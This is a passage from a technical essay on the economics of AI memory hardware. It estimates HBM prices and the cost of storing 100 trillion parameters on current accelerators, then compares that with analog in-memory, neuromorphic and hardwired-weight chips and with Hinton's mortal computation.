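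Chip designers have responded by putting more memory on each accelerator. By Epoch AI's estimate, all the AI chips that makers have shipped since 2022 could together read 70 million terabytes from memory every second, and this combined bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year. Computing capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year. The supply of fast memory is therefore keeping pace with computing capacity, but only because companies are spending more on memory.

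The 2026 survey *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* by Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala describes a much steeper imbalance, in which language models grow 240-fold every two years and memory only twofold. Language models can't be growing that fast now. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, so at that rate a 2022 model would have had 42 trillion, but the largest open models of 2026 have between one and two trillion.

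### What HBM costs

All the available HBM prices are analysts' estimates or press reports. The Machine Behind AI, an online guide with no named author, gives prices per stack for three generations. Notebookcheck reports the same price for HBM4, $500. The last row of the table converts TrendForce's estimate for 2027 to gigabytes.

| Generation | Price per stack | Capacity of stack | Price per gigabyte | HBM for 100 TB |
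|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | $200 | 24 GB | $8.30 | $830,000 |
| HBM3E | $300 | 36 GB | $8.30 | $830,000 |
| HBM4, 2026 | $500 | 36 GB | $14 | $1.4 million |
| HBM4, 2027 forecast | – | – | $24–44 | $2.4–4.4 million |

The first two rows are uncertain. Ma and Patterson's price series rises by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the figures in those rows show no change. Epoch AI's component data allow a rough check. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 for about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. If these were 24-gigabyte stacks, the price matches the table, but if they were older-generation 16-gigabyte stacks, it was $12.50 per gigabyte.

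The rise since then is clearer, and forecasters underestimated it. In May 2025, TrendForce predicted a premium of more than 30% for the new generation in *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025), but the table shows 67%. That September, TrendForce still expected HBM3E to become cheaper in 2026, as the title of its *2026 Global HBM* (2025) shows. By the end of the year, makers were planning to raise its price by about 20%.

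Buyers usually agree HBM prices for a year at a time, so these did not follow the rapid rise in ordinary DRAM prices. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, and that TrendForce expected it to cost only one to two times as much by the end of 2026. The reported HBM4 price of $14 per gigabyte is even below September's $24 contract price for DDR5 chips. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports that TrendForce found HBM had become less profitable than some server modules.

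This can't last, because makers would move production to the more profitable product. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) predicts that HBM contract prices will rise to several times their current level in 2027. A gigabyte of HBM would then cost three to five times as much as in the HBM3 generation, according to the forecast in the table.

### Memory's share of an accelerator's cost

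Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI accelerators in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. It used company accounts, supplier filings and analysts' reports to estimate what each accelerator designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon costs to build. It split that cost into memory, processor chips, packaging and other parts, then multiplied by the number of accelerators produced each quarter. Processor chips made up about 13% of the total.

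Memory's latest share ranges from 60% to 67% if only the memory cost is uncertain, and from 54% to 73% if the memory cost is at one extreme and all other costs are at the other. Wing VC estimates that memory makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of a B200, which is plausible because the B200 has much less memory than the B300. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

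Buyers pay far more than the component cost, so memory makes up a much smaller share of the purchase price. At $8.30 per gigabyte, the 288 gigabytes in a B300 cost Nvidia about $2,400, or 6% of the $42,000 price. Across the industry, the share is about a sixth, based on Epoch AI's figures for 2025. Its sales data add up to about $196 billion, and its component estimates imply that roughly $32 billion of HBM went into AI chips. One reason the industry share is higher is that Google and Amazon get their own chips for little more than the cost of production. Epoch AI may also assume higher HBM prices than those in the table.

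Nvidia could therefore absorb a large increase in memory prices. If HBM rose to $24–44 per gigabyte, the memory in a B300 would cost $6,900 to $12,700. That would reduce Nvidia's profit, but the accelerator would still sell for several times the cost of its memory. A shortage is harder to deal with, because Nvidia can't use its profit margin to buy memory that hasn't been made.

### Fewer layers on Rubin Ultra

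Until mid-2026, Nvidia planned to use 12-layer stacks of a faster generation, HBM4E, in Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia was also considering 8-layer HBM4E and the older HBM4 with either 8 or 12 layers, but had not made a final decision. Several cloud companies were also considering using less HBM in the chips they design themselves.

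TrendForce gives two reasons. Makers have too few DRAM wafers to meet demand in 2027, even though TrendForce expects them to ship 50–60% more bits of HBM than in 2026. They also might not have 12-layer HBM4E ready for mass production on time. TrendForce says Nvidia cares most about connection speed, so it would rather give up layers. A shorter stack has as many data pins as a taller one and can deliver data just as fast.

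Changing from 12 layers to 8 cuts the capacity of each accelerator by a third, but the same supply of DRAM chips is enough for 50% more accelerators. However, the bits become more expensive. IT之家 reports that 8-layer HBM would cost 10–20% more per gigabit in 2027, because the cost of the base chip is spread over fewer layers. If B is the fixed cost of a stack, d the cost of each DRAM layer and n the number of layers, the cost per bit is proportional to

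(B + n × d) ÷ n = B ÷ n + d

If an 8-layer stack costs 10% more per bit than a 12-layer stack, B equals the cost of three DRAM layers. If it costs 20% more, B equals the cost of eight. A large part of an HBM stack's cost therefore goes to things other than storing bits, and cheaper DRAM cells would not reduce that part.

SemiAnalysis had expected Rubin Ultra to carry a terabyte of memory per accelerator, so about 100 accelerators would have met the 100-terabyte target for a brain-sized model. With fewer memory layers, the same model would need more accelerators, which would mean paying for more processors as well.

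### The 100-terabyte target on current accelerators

The calculation for the B300, with 288 gigabytes and 8 terabytes per second, runs:

- accelerators needed: 100,000 GB ÷ 288 GB = 347, or about 350
- combined bandwidth: 347 × 8 TB/s = about 2,800 TB/s
- one full read: 100 TB ÷ 2,800 TB/s = 0.036 seconds
- HBM alone: $830,000 at the HBM3E price
- accelerators: 350 × $42,000 = $14.7 million

SemiAnalysis lists only 268 of the 288 gigabytes as usable, which would raise the number of accelerators needed to about 373. In practice a buyer would get five racks, with 360 accelerators and 103.5 terabytes, leaving a few terabytes for key-value caches.

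Epoch AI's price covers only the accelerator. Ordinary processors, networking and racks might add another 30%, bringing the system to about $19 million, but that percentage is a guess and leaves out the building. Electricity costs much less than the hardware. If each accelerator uses around 1,000 watts, which is Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 350 of them would use about $250,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

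The next table repeats the calculation with 4-bit weights and for a model that reads only 5% of its weights per token. The ideal time assumes full bandwidth and a single user. The realistic speed uses Epoch AI's 30% efficiency and 5-millisecond delay, which may be optimistic for a model spread over several racks.

| 100 trillion parameters | Accelerators | Ideal time per token | Realistic speed | HBM alone | Whole system |
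|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, all weights read | 350 | 36 ms | 8 tokens/s | $830,000 | $19 million |
| 4 bits, all weights read | 175 | 36 ms | 8 tokens/s | $420,000 | $9.5 million |
| 8 bits, 5% read | 350 | 1.8 ms | 90 tokens/s | $830,000 | $19 million |
| 4 bits, 5% read | 175 | 1.8 ms | 90 tokens/s | $420,000 | $9.5 million |

Halving the bits per weight halves the cost but does not make the model faster, because half as many accelerators have half the total bandwidth. A developer who kept all 350 accelerators would get a faster model but would not save money. Reading only 5% of the weights also makes the model faster, but it does not reduce the memory needed.

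These sums are small for a large developer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025. Together, those racks have about 435,000 terabytes of HBM, more than 4,000 times the 100-terabyte target. If the synapse count is the right measure, brain-sized working memory is already available for $19 million, though not for $1,000.

Kurzweil and the 2008 roadmap both assumed that memory would keep getting ten times cheaper about every five years. If accelerator memory instead continues to take 17.5 years to get ten times cheaper, the $19 million system will still cost about $1.9 million in the early 2040s, and higher HBM prices would make the wait longer. Nvidia could lower the price sooner by accepting a smaller profit, since the HBM3E is only about 4% of the system's cost, but the memory alone would still cost $830,000.

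### How much lower precision can save

The price per parameter depends on the price of a bit and the number of bits per parameter. A P100 can hold 8 billion 16-bit parameters, at about $960 per billion in 2025 dollars. A GB300 can hold 576 billion 4-bit parameters, at about $73 per billion. The cost has fallen 13-fold in nine years, or about tenfold every eight years. Lower precision contributed a factor of 4, and cheaper memory capacity contributed a factor of 3.3.

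Four-bit weights are already common for the largest open models. Epoch AI assumed them for Kimi K2.6, and SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists results for a 4-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go below the current 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Going from 4 bits to 2 would halve the memory once, which is worth about five years of progress at a rate of tenfold every 17.5 years.

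Below a certain precision, weights with fewer bits also store less knowledge. In the experiments on memorised facts, a full model rounded to 4 bits lost more knowledge than the memory savings justified, and a 1-bit weight cannot store two bits of knowledge in any format. A forecaster who counts parameters would record a saving each time precision was reduced, even when the network had become less capable.

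### How much sparse models can save

A mixture of experts saves reading only when it has few users. Suppose that each user's token needs a random 5% of the weights. With N users at once, the share that the accelerators must read is

share read = 1 − 0.95^N

Serving one user requires reading 5% of the weights at each step, serving ten requires 40%, and serving a hundred requires more than 99%. Epoch AI also finds that the saving from reading only some of the weights disappears in large batches. A provider with hundreds of simultaneous users therefore reads nearly the whole model at each step and has to keep all of it in fast memory.

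The larger saving is in arithmetic, since each token still passes through only 5% of the weights. Three GB300 racks holding 100 trillion 4-bit parameters would cost about $12 million, spread over four years. With Epoch AI's efficiency figures, a single user would pay about $900 per million tokens, compared with about $9,500 if the model used all its weights for each token. If a thousand users shared each read of the weights and their prompts were short, either model would cost about $10 per million tokens, because both would read nearly all their weights at each step.

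The saving in arithmetic matters most when prompts are long. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, a model that uses all its weights would cost about $80 per million output tokens, because the processors would spend most of their time on the prompts. A model that uses 5% of its weights would still cost about $10, because the accelerators can do the arithmetic in the time they need to read from memory. These figures cover only hardware at full use and assume caches ten times the size of Kimi K2.6's. For comparison, GPT-5.5 sold for about $30 per million output tokens in May 2026, plus a charge for the prompt.

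With a single user, a sparse model could also run from slower memory. Reading 100 terabytes from DDR5 modules takes about 1.3 seconds, so reading 5% takes about 65 milliseconds if the selected weights are spread evenly across the modules. The model could then produce up to 15 tokens a second, which is fast enough for a conversation, and it would need far fewer processors. In most years DDR5 would also be cheaper than HBM, but at late-2026 contract prices the DDR5 chips would cost more.

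## Chips that store weights where they compute

Accelerators with HBM can run a network of 100 trillion parameters, but when serving a single user they spend nearly all their time fetching weights. In-memory computing avoids this by doing the arithmetic inside the memory array that stores the weights. Companies and government programmes have talked of brain-like hardware with trillions of synapses since 2008, but by late 2026 the largest analog chips still held fewer than 100 million weights each, about a millionth of the 100 trillion in the 100-terabyte target. Chips that fix a model's weights permanently in their circuits hold several billion.

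### A two-by-two crossbar

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of inputs by a grid of weights and adds up the results. A crossbar does this with two sets of wires. The horizontal wires carry the inputs as voltages, the vertical wires collect the outputs as currents, and a small device connects the two wires at each crossing. Each device stores one weight as its conductance G, which is how easily it lets current through.

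By Ohm's law, a device with conductance G under a voltage V passes a current of G × V, so each device does one multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a wire add up, so each vertical wire does the addition. Here is an example with two inputs, two outputs and conductances in microsiemens:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 3 | 1 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 2 | 4 |

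- current in column 1: 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 microamperes
- current in column 2: 1 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 microamperes

The crossbar does all four multiplications at once, and no weight has to move. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 wires would do a million multiplications in a single step.

These chips could hold each parameter in a single device, which is attractive for models with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Memory cells are among the smallest things that factories make in bulk, and some can take more than two states, so one cell might replace the eight that a one-byte weight needs in DRAM. But each version of the idea trades off speed, precision, density and energy, according to Roy's 2026 World Economic Forum article, *AI is hitting a wall*.

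### What the crossbar costs in practice

IBM and Micron built the densest analog chip so far. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how they bonded a logic chip onto a wafer of 3D flash, whose cells store the weights as conductances. The prototype has four arrays, each with 48 tiers of 512 × 256 weights, for a total of about 25 million weights.

One device per parameter is too few, because a conductance can't be negative. A signed weight needs two devices, one counted as positive and the other as negative. A weight of −2, for example, could be stored as 1 on the positive device and 3 on the negative one. The IBM and Micron chip uses four flash cells per weight because it also accepts negative inputs. Networks whose inputs are never negative need only two.

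Most of the chip's area goes to the circuits around the memory cells. Every column needs a converter to turn its current into a digital number for the next layer, and every row needs a circuit to turn numbers into voltages. In the prototype, these circuits and their controls take up about 5 square millimetres, while the flash cells take up about 0.25. The chip therefore holds 5 million weights per square millimetre, but would hold 100 million if it consisted only of cells. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best current flash at about 30 gigabits per square millimetre, which is 3.75 billion one-byte weights. The prototype thus needs 750 times as much area per weight as flash that only stores data. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink the surrounding circuits considerably, since the prototype carries many features for testing.

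A larger array would spread the converters over more weights, because an N by N crossbar has N² weights but only about 2N circuits along its edges. However, heat in the wires can grow faster than the number of weights. If every device adds the same current to its column, the current grows steadily along the wire, and the heat in each stretch of wire grows with the square of the current. The total heat grows as N³ for one column and as N⁴ for all N columns, so doubling N gives four times as many weights and sixteen times as much heat in the wires. Wright and colleagues think most very large crossbars would run into this scaling, although their results depended heavily on what they assumed about the wires. They report that the largest programmable arrays store about a million parameters.

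Analog values are also imprecise. If the device in row 1, column 1 of the example above has a conductance of 3.3 instead of 3, the first output is 0.86 instead of 0.8, and nothing in the circuit corrects the error. Narayanan and colleagues aimed for 16 levels per flash cell, which is 4 bits, but measured errors equivalent to using digital weights with between 3 and 4 bits. They tested an image-recognition network with 11 million weights, doing the multiplications on the chip and the rest in software. With ten image categories, accuracy fell from 96.39% to 95.96%. With a hundred, it fell further, from 79.8% to 76.57%, presumably because finer distinctions leave less room for error.

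Some devices change after the chip has written them. Phase-change memory, which stores a value in the mix of crystalline and glassy material, loses conductance roughly according to

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t ÷ t₀)^(−ν)

where ν is typically about 0.05. Between one minute and one day after writing, the conductance falls by 30%, and after a year it has fallen by almost half. A chip could correct for this by scaling its outputs if all devices drifted equally, but ν varies from device to device. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes a cell that has a conducting liner next to the phase-change material. The liner carries much of the current during a read, so changes in the material matter less, and the amount of material is small, so writing takes less energy.

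Writing weights is slow as well. The flash prototype erases a whole block and then sets the devices to their targets one at a time, at voltages so high that the logic chip has to disconnect itself. Training changes every weight thousands of times, so nearly all these chips run networks already trained on ordinary hardware.

Computing where the weights are stored should save time and energy. The flash prototype multiplies one tier in 360 nanoseconds, so it can work through all 48 tiers in 17 microseconds. A B300 accelerator needs 36 milliseconds to read its HBM once, about 2,000 times as long, although the HBM holds far more. The energy savings are less clear. The prototype does 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt, while Katti and colleagues give 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100. The H100 figure is a peak that counts skipped multiplications by zero, and the chip gets near its peak only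 when many users share each weight. Even so, the analog chip has not yet shown a tenfold advantage.

### Memristors and 3D XPoint

Hopes for brain-sized analog hardware rose in 2008, when Stan Williams's group at Hewlett-Packard announced that it had made a memristor. A memristor, short for "memory resistor", is a device whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. It keeps that resistance without power, which makes it well suited to storing a weight in a crossbar. In September 2010, SK hynix (2010), then called Hynix, announced that it would work with HP to develop the device into a commercial memory called ReRAM. Hynix claimed a storage capacity "many times greater" than that of competing technologies and suggested that ReRAM could replace flash, DRAM and hard disks. It also said that memristors can do logic, so the chips that hold data might one day compute with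 it too.

HP's Williams told the New York Times in April 2010 that memristors could store 20 gigabytes per square centimetre within three years, and he later expected products by the end of 2013. Communications of the ACM repeated the estimate of about three years. By 2014 the date had slipped, as the press article *HP the Machine* reports, and HP planned to use memristors in a new kind of computer called The Machine. HP never sold a memristor memory. The prototype of The Machine it showed in 2017 had 160 terabytes of conventional DRAM. That was enough to hold 100 trillion one-byte weights, but at that year's prices the memory would have cost over a million dollars.

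Current flash stores 30 gigabits per square millimetre, or 375 gigabytes per square centimetre, almost 19 times the density Williams forecast for memristors.

3D XPoint did reach the market. When Intel and Micron announced it in July 2015, they claimed it was up to 1,000 times as fast as flash, survived up to 1,000 times as many rewrites, and was ten times as dense as DRAM. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart one of the first chips and measured 0.62 gigabits per square millimetre, three to five times the density of DRAM at the time and about a quarter that of 3D flash. The first data-centre drives responded perhaps only ten times as fast as flash drives, because the rest of the drive also takes time.

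Intel charged $1,520 for a 375-gigabyte drive in 2017, or about $4 per gigabyte. At that price, 100 terabytes cost $405,000, roughly half the price of the same amount of DRAM that year. But DRAM fell below $3 per gigabyte by the end of 2019, and flash was far cheaper for anyone who could accept slower access. Micron gave up on the technology in 2021. Intel followed in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of unsold stock. At the DRAM prices of late 2026, a memory at $4 per gigabyte would have sold easily, if Intel could have made it at a profit.

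3D XPoint stored data but did no arithmetic. Many in-memory designs need its structure, with a cell at each crossing of two wires and several stacked layers.

### SyNAPSE and the neuromorphic machines

The American defence research agency DARPA started the SyNAPSE programme in 2008. DARPA described its vision as low-power electronic computers "that scale to biological levels". Such hardware is called neuromorphic because it imitates the way neurons send brief pulses, or spikes, and stay idle the rest of the time.

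Nanowerk (2008) reported that the contractor HRL Laboratories aimed for 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses. The slides *A Compiler for Scalable Placement and Routing* give a design goal of 10 billion synapses per square centimetre at one watt. IBM, the other main contractor, stated the largest goal but gave no date for reaching it. According to *IBM creates new foundation to program SyNAPSE chips inspired by human brain* (2013), it wanted a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt and fit into two litres.

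In August 2014, IBM presented TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons and 256 million synapses that used 70 milliwatts (IBM, 2014). IBM had also linked 16 of the chips into a system with 4 billion synapses, and it said that such systems would eventually reach 100 trillion. But DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) noted that the chip had "orders of magnitude fewer" synapses than a brain. HRL's chip of the same year had 576 neurons.

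TrueNorth used impressively little power, but it fell far short of the density goal. The chip covers 4.3 square centimetres and holds about 60 million synapses per square centimetre, about 1/170 of the 10 billion on the slides. Its synapses are also simpler than the parameters of most networks. Each is either on or off, and its signal can have only four strengths, set at the receiving neuron. A hundred trillion such on-off synapses would store 12.5 terabytes.

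Modha, who led the project at IBM, next wanted to put 4,096 chips into one rack, which would hold a trillion synapses and use about 4 kilowatts. A hundred of these racks would have reached 100 trillion synapses but used 400 times the power in the original goal. IBM did simulate 100 trillion simple synapses on the Sequoia supercomputer, but the simulation ran 1,500 times slower than real time.

TrueNorth stores its synapses in bulky SRAM, and so do most of its successors. Intel's Hala Point, completed in 2024, links 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey of August 2025 has more than 2 billion neurons and, by the university's account, over 100 billion synapses. These were the largest neuromorphic machines by synapse count announced by then. About 780 Hala Points would be needed for 100 trillion synapses, and at Intel's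 maximum of 2,600 watts each, they would use 2 megawatts. That is almost six times as much as the 350 accelerators that hold the same number of one-byte weights.

Neuromorphic machines have a power advantage on suitable tasks. A chip that reacts only to spikes saves energy when its input rarely changes, as with a camera watching an empty room. It would save less on a language model, which keeps most of its network busy for every token. Katti and colleagues, who favour neuromorphic designs, say that spiking networks are still hard to train and program. They expect the chips to be used in sensors and robots, but think data centres are unlikely to install them beside Nvidia's accelerators in the near term.

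### Mythic and the analog chips since

Mythic, an American start-up, used flash cells as analog weights and sold the chips for cameras and drones. Its *Twenty Trillion Synapses Part Two* (2021) described the goal of a palm-sized device with the equivalent of 20 trillion synapses, but gave no date or price. The company wrote that this needed a 100,000-fold increase in capacity, which implies that it started from about 200 million weights. It claimed that analog computing combined with dense non-volatile memory would be 1,000 times as energy-efficient as digital computing and would fit eight times as much information into the same memory.

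Mythic's founders described their chip at a conference in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues list it as holding about 80 million weights in 190 square millimetres, so the device in the palm would have needed 250,000 of these chips. It performs 5.2 trillion operations per second per watt, about the same as Katti and colleagues' figure for the H100, although Mythic used a much older and cheaper manufacturing process. The company ran out of money in late 2022. New investors revived it the next year, and it raised another $125 million at the end of 2025.

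Research chips hold even fewer weights. *Frequency Synchronization Circuit Model for Analog Vector-Matrix Multiplication in the Frequency Domain* (2026) cites an early phase-change experiment with 165,000 synapses. IBM's largest phase-change chip, from 2023, holds about 8.9 million weights, and five of them together ran most of a speech-recognition network. Resistive memory, the family that includes the memristor, is further behind. A 2025 chip in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison holds 65,536 weights and recognises handwritten digits.

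Very few language models have run on analog hardware. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a 2019 model, on IBM's phase-change chip. ALBERT was convenient because its twelve layers share the same weights, so the chip needs to store only one layer. ALBERT classifies sentences and can't write answers as current models do. The 2026 flash chip has so far run only image recognition.

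### Weights fixed in the circuit

Much of the trouble with analog arrays comes from having to write the weights. A designer who doesn't need to change the weights can build them into the chip during manufacture. Wright and colleagues cite a comparison in which a programmable cell is more than ten times as large as a read-only one, and a read-only array also needs no circuits for writing. They argue that building a chip for a single network is now more plausible because a few general-purpose models handle most tasks and their developers replace them about once a year.

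HC1, the first chip from the Canadian start-up Taalas, stores the weights of Llama 3.1 8B where it computes with them. Meta published this language model, which has 8 billion parameters, in 2024. *Ankhdjet* (2026) explains, citing the company's patent filing, that each storage cell is a single transistor. Changing the model means changing only two of the masks the factory uses to print the chip's metal layers. The arithmetic is digital, so noise and drift are not a concern.

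Taalas's founder, Bajic, reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly ten times the previous best. He says it costs a twentieth as much to build as competing systems and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas made these measurements itself. Bajic acknowledges that the chip stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, which makes the model somewhat worse. Customers can adjust a model slightly with small programmable adapters, but a new model requires new chips, which take about two months. Taalas planned to put a leading model on its next generation of chips in the winter of 2026–27.

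Bajic also claims "DRAM-level density", which does not hold for the chip as a whole. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* gives the chip's area as up to 815 square millimetres. At that size, it stores about 10 million parameters, or 30 to 60 million bits, per square millimetre, compared with several hundred million bits for current DRAM chips. The claim may be true of the storage cells alone, since the same silicon also does the arithmetic.

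AMD evidently found the results convincing, since it announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reports that AMD wants to combine the technology with its own accelerators. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) puts the price at up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions Taalas still has to meet.

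Academic designs go further on paper. *BitROM* (2025) stores two weights in each transistor, each limited to −1, 0 or 1, so its basic array of 2,048 by 1,024 transistors holds about 4.2 million weights. *Ankhdjet* notes that the BitROM design existed only as a layout, and offers a free program that turns a published model with such weights into the masks for a chip.

The most detailed cost estimate comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. They began by working out what it would take to fix the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a separate multiplying circuit for each weight. The answer was 176,000 square millimetres of silicon and over 200 different sets of masks, at a cost of $6 billion. Their solution uses the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. For each output, the chip has one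 region for every value, and metal wires lead each input to the region that matches its weight. The region first adds up its inputs and then multiplies once, since

a × x₁ + a × x₂ + a × x₃ = a × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

The design stores the weights as a pattern of wires in a few upper metal layers, so all the chips can share 60 of their 70 masks, including the most expensive ones. It needs 16 chips with a total area of 13,232 square millimetres. The team estimates one-off costs of $184 million for the first version and $44 million for each later change of weights.

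Liu and colleagues calculate that the system, which nobody has built, would be 5,555 times as fast as an H100. This overstates the advantage because it implies that an H100 produces only 45 tokens per second. That is roughly what one user would get, but an H100 serving many users at once can produce thousands. Their estimate of the cost advantage over three years, about 8.6-fold if the weights are changed once a year, is more believable.

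The next table shows how many units of each kind it would take to store 100 trillion weights. The weights range in precision from one bit in TrueNorth to eight bits in the B300.

| Chip or system | Where the weights are | Weights per unit | Units for 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (2014) | SRAM | 256 million | 390,000 |
| Mythic's chip (2022) | Analog flash | 80 million | 1.3 million |
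| IBM's phase-change chip (2023) | Phase-change memory | 8.9 million | 11 million |
| Hala Point, whole system (2024) | SRAM | 128 billion | 780 |
| Resistive-memory chip (2025) | Resistive memory | 65,536 | 1.5 billion |
| IBM and Micron's prototype (2026) | Analog 3D flash | 25 million | 4 million |
| Taalas HC1 (2026) | Read-only cells | 8 billion | 12,500 |
| Liu and colleagues' design | Metal wiring | 7.5 billion | 13,300 |
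| Nvidia B300, for comparison | HBM | 288 billion | 350 |

The masks for fixed-weight chips would cost much more than the silicon. Every chip holds a different part of the model, so it needs some masks of its own. Liu and colleagues put the cost of changing the weights at $2.8 million per chip, which comes to $37 billion for 13,300 chips. A system of accelerators with the same capacity costs about $19 million. Even if the fixed-weight chips cost nothing to make, their maker would have to sell almost 2,000 complete copies at that price to recover the cost of the masks, and would have to pay for new masks for the next model. Fixing the weights therefore makes more sense for a small model that millions of people use than for a single brain-sized one.

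Wright and colleagues propose getting rid of the masks and the transistors too. In their main example, a block of glass stores each parameter as a tiny variation in how strongly it bends light, and the network runs when a laser pulse passes through. Each parameter takes up about a cubic micrometre, so 100 trillion would fit into roughly 110 cubic centimetres, less than a coffee cup. They want such large models partly because they think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence needs 10^15 parameters or more, since brains have 10^14 synapses and biological neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. They call the hardware "purely hypothetical" and describe their figures for the surrounding equipment as rough guesses.

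### Mortal computation

Copies of a network running on imprecise hardware may not be identical. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, argued in a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, that accepting these differences might save a great deal of energy and money.

Hinton's argument starts from the fact that digital computers are designed to follow instructions exactly. The same weights therefore give the same results on any of them, and a network survives the loss of any particular machine. But this exactness takes power to keep every transistor clearly on or off, and precise factories to make billions of them alike. If a network instead learns on the device it will run on, learning can work around the device's flaws, or even make use of them, without anyone needing to know what they are. The hardware could then be analog, cheap and irregular, and Hinton imagined that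 one might grow it instead of manufacturing it. He thought this might be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts.

The learned weights would be useless in any other device, because no other device has the same flaws. When the hardware fails, the knowledge is lost, which is why Hinton called this "mortal computation".

This hardware also needs a different way to learn. The standard method, backpropagation, needs an exact description of the network's calculation to work out how each weight contributed to an error. In Hinton's alternative, the network sees real examples and false ones. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity is high for the real examples and low for the false ones, without information about the other layers. He reported that this was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well on several of the small problems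 he tried.

The inability to copy weights is a serious drawback. A developer today trains a model once and installs it on thousands of machines. With mortal hardware, each machine would have to learn for itself, and the cost of training it would far outweigh the savings from a cheaper device. One machine could teach another through distillation, in which the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, but this is slow. A network with 100 trillion parameters can hold about 200 trillion bits of knowledge. If each token in the teacher's answers conveys at most 17 bits, the limit for a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, the student needs at least 12 trillion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, one teacher would take 3,700 years to produce them. Passing on the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens would speed this up, but copying 100 terabytes of digital weights over a fast network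 connection takes only a few hours.

Hinton came to see copying as a decisive advantage of digital networks over brains. In lectures in 2023, he said that thousands of identical copies of a network can learn from different data and then share what they learned by exchanging weight changes.

The analog chips of 2026 are not mortal in Hinton's sense. Narayanan and colleagues trained their network in software and then set each flash cell to a prescribed level, so they could program a second chip the same way. Much of the converters' calibration and the careful writing of the cells serves to make one chip behave like another, and Hinton's proposal would remove the need for that work.

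### Multi-bit memory and the advantage of volume

Katti and colleagues argue more broadly for replacing DRAM and SRAM with a memory that keeps its contents without power and stores several bits per cell. This would save the energy used for refreshing and increase density. Their preferred candidate is a ferroelectric diode, a thin film of aluminium scandium nitride between two metal contacts. A voltage shifts the film's electric polarisation, which determines how much current passes. The device conducts mainly in one direction, which stops stray currents from leaking through neighbouring cells, so a crossbar doesn't need a transistor at every crossing. The researchers report 3 to 5 bits per cell, reads and writes in under 10 nanoseconds, and storage for more than ten years.

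Jariwala, one of the three, helped develop the device, so these are partly an inventor's claims. The largest array so far has 128 by 128 cells, or 2 kilobytes. The three suggest that smaller cells could fit 100 megabytes into a similar area. A million arrays of that capacity would hold 100 terabytes.

NAND flash is already non-volatile, multi-bit and cheap. The new memories could offer the same low cost at the speed of DRAM. However, storing more bits per cell is a one-time gain, and five bits per cell cut the cost per bit to a fifth at best. At DRAM's old rate of progress, its cost fell that much in little more than three years, so the gain was too small to justify the risk of a new material. At the rate since 2010, the same drop takes almost ten years, which makes the case for a new material stronger.

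The usual reply is that standard memory is cheap because factories make so much of it. Jim Handy, who forecast the price gap between flash and disk, bases this argument on the history of flash. A flash chip could hold about twice as many bits as a DRAM chip of the same size, yet flash cost more per gigabyte until about 2004, when its production volume had become comparable to DRAM's. He says 3D XPoint never reached that scale, and that Intel lost billions of dollars selling it below cost in the hope of reaching the necessary volume.

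If the cost of a product falls by 20% with every doubling of the total amount ever made, a newcomer with a thousandth of the established memory's cumulative output is ten doublings behind. Its cells cost about nine times as much, since 0.8^10 is 0.11, and storing five bits per cell does not make up for that. This rough estimate overstates the disadvantage for designs that use existing factories and equipment, as Katti and colleagues intend theirs to, because those designs benefit from much of what the industry has already learned.

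The IBM and Micron prototype is based on 3D flash to take advantage of the enormous quantities that factories already produce. But it needs a custom flash wafer as well as a logic chip. At its present density, 100 trillion weights would take about 280 flash wafers and 280 logic wafers, while ordinary flash could store the same number of one-byte weights on less than half a wafer.
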